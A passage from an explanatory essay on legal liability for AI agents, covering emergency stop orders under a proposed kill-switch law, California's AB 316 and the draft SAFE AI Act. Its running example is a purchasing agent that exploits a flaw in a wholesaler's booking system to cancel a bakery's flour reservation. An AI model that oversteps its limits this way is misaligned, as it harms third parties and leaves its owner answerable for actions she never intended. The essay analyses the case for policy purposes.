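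Letting more people stop an agent creates a further risk. If anyone who complained could have a purchasing agent halted, the bakery might have saved its flour, but a rival caterer could also make a false complaint and leave the firm without food on the morning of a wedding. A wholesaler could reasonably freeze the disputed reservation while it checked with both customers, but it would need better evidence to halt all of the firm's orders.

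A stop also needs quick review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order, which would remain in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Customers would get notice where practicable, but no right of appeal and no compensation.

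### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. An owner therefore can't defeat a claim merely by saying that her agent acted on its own, so Matthias's responsibility gap is no longer a complete defense in a Californian court. The law doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an AI system.

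But AB 316 does not make the owner liable. The bakery must still prove every part of its claim, and she can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. If the case came before a Californian judge who was willing to award purely financial losses, the owner could not argue that the agent, rather than she, had chosen to cancel the flour, but she could argue that nobody would expect a purchasing agent to exploit a flaw in a wholesaler's booking system. She could probably also argue that the flour was gone before any alarm could have woken her, which bears on whether an alarm would have prevented the loss.

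The time to intervene therefore still matters under AB 316, as evidence of what a careful owner could have achieved. Lawyers will try to present the forbidden argument as a permitted one, and judges will sometimes struggle to tell them apart, because a more autonomous agent's actions are harder to foresee. The law is still useful because it focuses the dispute on what the defendant knew and did before the agent started. A provider whose own tests had shown the agent exploiting flaws would have trouble calling the cancellation unforeseeable.

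### Liability for what nobody intended

The draft SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal by two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a dangerous model halted, but the liability clause does not depend on whether anybody could have stopped the model. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that another Democrat, Lori Trahan, has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

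The SAFE AI Act's clause fits the bakery's case better than the other American rules do. The bakery is a third party, and neither the owner nor the provider intended the agent to cancel its reservation. If the clause covers financial losses and the agent runs on a model within the bill's scope, the provider would have to pay even if it had left out a stop button, or had sold the owner one that she didn't use because she was asleep.

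The main dispute would then be about intention. If a rival told its agent to cancel the bakery's flour order, the rival intended the cancellation, and the bakery should sue the rival. The answer is less clear if the owner tells her agent to get flour "whatever it takes". The provider would argue that she had accepted the cancellation in advance. The bakery would answer that she had accepted only higher prices and longer drives. A court could read the instruction, which is better evidence than an estimate of how quickly she might have woken up.

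If only the developer is liable, though, the owner has little reason to write careful instructions. Kahn suggests that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A provider that has to pay for every purchasing agent's mistakes may decide to run the purchasing business itself and keep the profits too.

The bill would let states keep stronger laws, such as AB 316. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the power to order a halt would take effect almost immediately. If the liability clause is among the delayed measures, the government could stop a dangerous model long before people harmed by it could use the new law to claim compensation.
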